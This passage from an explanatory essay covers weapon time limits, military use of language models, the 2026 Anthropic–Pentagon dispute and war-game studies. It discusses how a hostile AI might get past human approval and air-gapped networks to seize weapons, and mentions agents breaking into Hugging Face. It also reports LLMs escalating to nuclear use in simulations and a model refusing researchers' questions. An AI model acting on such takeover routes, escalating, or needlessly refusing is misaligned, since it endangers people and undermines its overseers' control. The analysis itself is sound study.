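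Finally, the rule has to specify what the weapon does when its time limit expires. A mine can deactivate where it lies, but an aircraft has to come down somewhere, and it can kill someone even if it isn't attacking anything, as the empty MiG did in Belgium. A drone could fly home or, if it can't navigate, make its warhead safe and come down in an empty area that its crew chose in advance. Blowing it up in the air would destroy the warhead but scatter debris over whatever was below. An uncrewed ship could stop, but other vessels might then run into it, as one drone boat did in the 2025 tests in California.

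A warhead that has been made safe still contains explosive, so somebody has to find it. Lithuania took four days to find the Gaižiūnai drone.

### Objections to time limits

A time limit can make a weapon much less useful. If a drone stops attacking after 30 minutes without contact, an enemy can defeat it by switching on a jammer and waiting. If an air-defence crew knew that a Harpy had to stop after one hour instead of nine, they could keep their radar off for that hour. An army might also launch more weapons to make up for the shorter searches, as with the batches of 30-day mines.

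But armies sometimes want a limit for their own reasons. The short timers on American mines in 1991 let American troops cross the same ground later. Commanders whose own radars or vehicles are near a loitering munition have a similar reason to want it to stop on time. A time limit probably hinders an army more when the weapon has to wait for an enemy to act than when the army knows roughly when and where it will need the weapon.

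A time limit is harder to verify on a drone than on a mine. An inspector can take a mine apart and test its battery, but a drone's time limit is likely to be a software setting, which its owner can change after the inspector leaves. To check it properly, inspectors would need access to the code and to every later update. Türkiye insisted in September that nobody should read the experts' report as requiring countries to share source code. A smaller battery would be easier to check, but it would take away the reserve a drone needs to fly home.

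A time limit also cannot prevent harm that happens before it expires. On 25 October 1944 the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo veered left, ran in a circle and hit the Tang about 20 seconds after launch, killing 78 of the 87 men on board. The 1907 rule that a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed would not have saved them. A timer short enough to protect the Tang would have stopped the torpedo after about 300 metres, too soon to reach most targets. Navies instead fitted torpedoes with devices that shut them down if they turned back towards the submarine that fired them.

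## Language models in military command

In the Terminator films, the main threat is Skynet, the computer network that commands the machines. A time limit on a drone or torpedo is little use against such a system, because it can send another weapon. There are no public reports of an army giving an AI model command of its weapons. But military headquarters now use language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text and can also operate other software. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with one of its suppliers over what these models may do.

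### What the models do now

The supplier was Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. American forces began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). These apparently included the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, though the public accounts don't explain what Claude did in it.

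The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, analyses battlefield data and helps to identify targets, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The US military and NATO use it, and Poland signed a five-year contract for it on 27 November 2026. The US military says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

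If a person approves each target that the software suggests, the weapon that attacks it is semi-autonomous. But software that only makes suggestions can still strongly influence which targets are attacked. If it sifts 5,000 possible targets and shows an officer the 50 it ranks highest, the officer can reject any of the 50 but is unlikely to look at the other 4,950.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

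In autumn 2025 the department was negotiating to put Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

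The department's directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so the clause's "any lawful use" could include them, though the clause alone would not have put Claude in charge of any weapon.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He acknowledged that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He said that he had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but that it had not accepted.

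His statement includes no error rates, so readers must partly trust his judgement. Anthropic was risking a contract worth up to $200 million, which makes its doubts more believable, although an AI company also benefits from a reputation for caution.

Hegseth's objection was about who makes military decisions. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as essential in the second.

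Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said the department's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. He signed the formal decision on 3 March.

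### Who could switch Claude off

The Pentagon also feared losing control of the software it used. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company did not object.

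A commander would have good reason to worry about software that might not work in a battle, but the department did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it had no access to a model after delivering it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the military's requests to Claude, alter the model or shut it down. The military version recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and its ban on autonomous warfare was only a promise in a contract.

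This also means Anthropic could not have intervened if Claude had started to give dangerous advice. Only the department and its contractors could have ended its use.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. The company's three "red lines" rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI (2026) says several other laboratories generally share these red lines. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had rejected.

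OpenAI relies more on technical limits. Its models run only in cloud data centres, and the company runs software that checks how the military uses them.

| | Anthropic's terms before the break | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General scope | Many military uses, including offensive cyber operations | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | The contract forbade lethal autonomous warfare | OpenAI says nobody may use its models to direct them |
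| Where the model runs | On the platforms of Anthropic's partners | Only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones |
| Ability to check | None once the model was in use | OpenAI runs and updates its own monitoring software |

People disagree about how firm OpenAI's limits are. In *Perfectly Transparent*, the blogger drew337494 argues that the contract only refers to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing but doesn't ban them. OpenAI has answered that its monitoring, the cloud-only arrangement, the contract and existing law together make it impossible to use its models in such weapons. If the blogger is right, part of this protection depends on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

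Restricting a language model to the cloud helps keep it out of weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a data centre. This restriction gives much less protection against a model that directs weapons from a headquarters, since that model could run in a data centre.

In July OpenAI published principles that repeat its ban on directing autonomous weapons, and the company supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

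### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic challenged Hegseth's decision in two courts because he had relied on two laws. On 27 August the court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The judge noted that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the decision, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". She found this hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

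On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the other law, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had good motives but held that motives didn't matter. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions for ever. The dissenting judge thought the law covered only deliberate subversion, not a company that openly enforces its terms.

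The majority also thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one for national security.

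The California ruling still blocks the first designation, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under the second. The Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with the company was 30 September (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The rulings are about procurement law and free speech, so they don't settle whether a language model is reliable enough to control weapons.

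### Why short flights give little protection

Suppose a command system sends out *r* single-use drones an hour, a share *w* of their targets are wrong, and people take *D* hours to notice the problem and stop the launches. If every drone hits its assigned target, then

wrong attacks = *r* × *w* × *D*.

If 40 drones launch every hour, 10% of them attack the wrong targets, and people take six hours to stop the launches, there are 40 × 0.10 × 6 = 24 wrong attacks. Each drone may fly for only 20 minutes, but its flight time doesn't affect this calculation. If people stopped the launches after one hour, there would be four wrong attacks.

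The attacks can also end because the army runs out of drones. If it has only 100 ready, it will use them all in two and a half hours, and about ten will have hit wrong targets. The relevant magazine depth is therefore that of the whole arsenal.

Human approval could prevent most of the harm. If an officer rejected nine out of ten wrong targets, the expected number of wrong attacks in six hours would fall from 24 to 2.4. But the officer would have to judge 240 targets in that time, or one every 90 seconds. Five officers sharing the work would have seven and a half minutes for each target, so hiring more officers may improve safety more than fitting smaller batteries.

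The officers also need information that doesn't come from the command system. Suppose a language model summarizes an old report that a building is a barracks, but the building has since become a school. The summary may be clear and convincing but leave out the report's date. An officer who sees only this summary won't find the mistake by spending more time on it. Other plans that draw on the same summary may repeat the error, so even drones with nothing else in common could attack wrong targets for the same reason.

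### What a system like Skynet would have to get past

A hostile AI system trying to seize an arsenal would face many obstacles. Many weapons fire only after a person approves the attack. Human approval matters most for nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Armed forces also keep many classified networks physically separate from the internet. Soldiers have to load missiles onto launchers, attach bombs to aircraft and refuel vehicles by hand.

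None of these obstacles is perfect. In 2008 malware got into classified American military networks, apparently on a USB drive. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges on a network that had no internet connection. Some weapons are also loaded in advance. A large American destroyer has more than 90 launch cells and may sail with most of them full, so a system that took control of the ship's weapons would not need anyone to load them.

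Still, a hostile system would have to get past several of these obstacles without being stopped. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got through digital barriers, but they didn't need to persuade people to carry out physical steps such as loading a missile.

The obstacles give less protection when the system makes an unintentional error and people trust it, because the people who could stop it will help it instead. An officer who believes the target list is correct will approve the attacks. Engineers will connect the system to other networks because it is useful, and ground crews will load the weapons because those are their orders.

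### How a brief attack can start a longer war

A wrong attack that lasts seconds can lead to months of fighting if the other side believes it was deliberate. The stray drones and missiles in Europe have not led to such fighting, but the governments concerned had time to examine the wreckage and talk to each other. A faster exchange might not give governments that time.

A false alarm can be dangerous even if no weapon has been fired. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would involve so few and reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov could not have ordered a strike, but if he had passed on the warning as real, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide whether to order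 one.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider how a smaller war could grow into one between great powers. Their model multiplies the rate of smaller wars, the chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides, the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that nobody defuses it. In symbols, the last factor is

1 − *R*,

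where *R* is the chance that governments defuse the crisis. If they defuse 95% of such crises, 5% lead to a great-power war. If AI shortens the time for talks and *R* falls to 90%, the share doubles to 10%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a small loss of time for diplomacy could matter a great deal.

The paper does not estimate the size of any of these effects. It notes that no proxy war became a great-power war during the Cold War, but attributes this to crisis management that was sometimes "barely successful" and relied partly on leaders having hours to decide. AI might also help, for instance by making it easier to verify what happened.

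### Language models in war games

In January 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a study of how five language models behave in simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran each of the five models ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

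All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are long out of date, and that version was never a normal consumer product.

The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people with models in *Human vs. Machine*, also first published in 2024. They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same game. The choices of people and models agreed considerably, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and the instructions, though telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

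In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, which tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model considered the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal. The simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to imitate accidents in war.

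At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive under a deadline. This last result is probably the most relevant to command, because commanders are most likely to rely on AI when they have little time.

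The 95% figure isn't an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Language models played both sides, nobody could die, and the designer chose a crisis between nuclear powers and gave them nuclear options. The models may have treated the crisis as fiction or as a game to win. They might have been more cautious with different instructions, and newer models may behave differently. Twenty-one games are also too few to give precise rates, especially when split among three models and several scenarios.

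But the games give reason to doubt that a model will be cautious just because it writes calm, well-reasoned text. They also suggest that an army should test a model under time pressure before relying on it, since an otherwise restrained model may lose that restraint when it faces a deadline.

### Losing machines instead of soldiers

Autonomous weapons could also make crises easier to settle, because leaders are under less pressure to avenge a machine than a dead soldier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off. He said he had learned that the strikes might kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

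The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found similar restraint among human players in the war games described in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Players generally retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. If that holds in real crises, replacing soldiers with machines on both sides of a tense border could make it easier for governments to back down.

This argument is strongest when a weapon hits another machine. If a misdirected weapon kills people, their government has the same reasons to retaliate as it would after an attack by soldiers. Leaders may also take more risks with machines because they have less to lose, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear. A border with many drones could therefore have more incidents, each less likely to start a war.

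Drones may cause more clashes than crewed patrols but make each one less likely to start a war, so the overall risk depends on both effects. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two clashes a year, each with a 1% chance of starting a war, while drones lead to ten. The annual risk with crews is about 2%. With drones, it is about 1% if each clash has a 0.1% chance of starting a war, and about 3% if each has a 0.3% chance. Lin-Greenberg's games support the idea that each clash is less dangerous with drones, but nobody knows how many clashes there would be on a real border or how likely each would be to start a war.

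### Does military use make advanced AI harder to control?

Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways that wars, even without great powers on both sides, could make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI. An army under pressure may deploy a capable system before anyone has made it safe. A government that has lost officials and officers to a long war may let AI do their work, which would give a system with hidden aims more information and power. And the confusion of war may make it harder to notice that a system is out of control, identify which one it is, and stop it.

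They call this the most speculative part of their work and do not try to estimate the risk. The risk also depends on smaller powers acquiring AI systems capable enough to be dangerous. Each of the three mechanisms could be weak or even reduce the risk. Armies may insist on predictable systems, AI may help officials without replacing them, and better monitoring could make trouble easier to detect.

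The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon offers some evidence for both views. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic hard to drop a limit that Anthropic considered necessary for safety, and it did so in peacetime negotiations that began months before the deadline. But the Pentagon complained that it might be unable to rely on the software, so it did care about control. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also evaluate each new version of Claude themselves before it is used, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

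Military demand could therefore bring funding for research that makes AI more reliable, including the joint work that Amodei offered. Some people also argue that democracies will need well-controlled military AI to defend themselves against dangerous systems built by others. But a model that reliably follows a commander's orders may be unsafe in other ways. For instance, an army might want a model that rarely refuses orders and keeps working when its links to headquarters fail. Both features would make the model harder to stop if it were pursuing the wrong goal.

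Armies have good reason to keep safety measures that only slightly slow a system down or limit what it can do, because an unpredictable system endangers their own soldiers. If the measures slow or limit the system a great deal, a country that is losing a war will be tempted to do without them. Kempkey and colleagues regard the size of this trade-off in future models as unknown.
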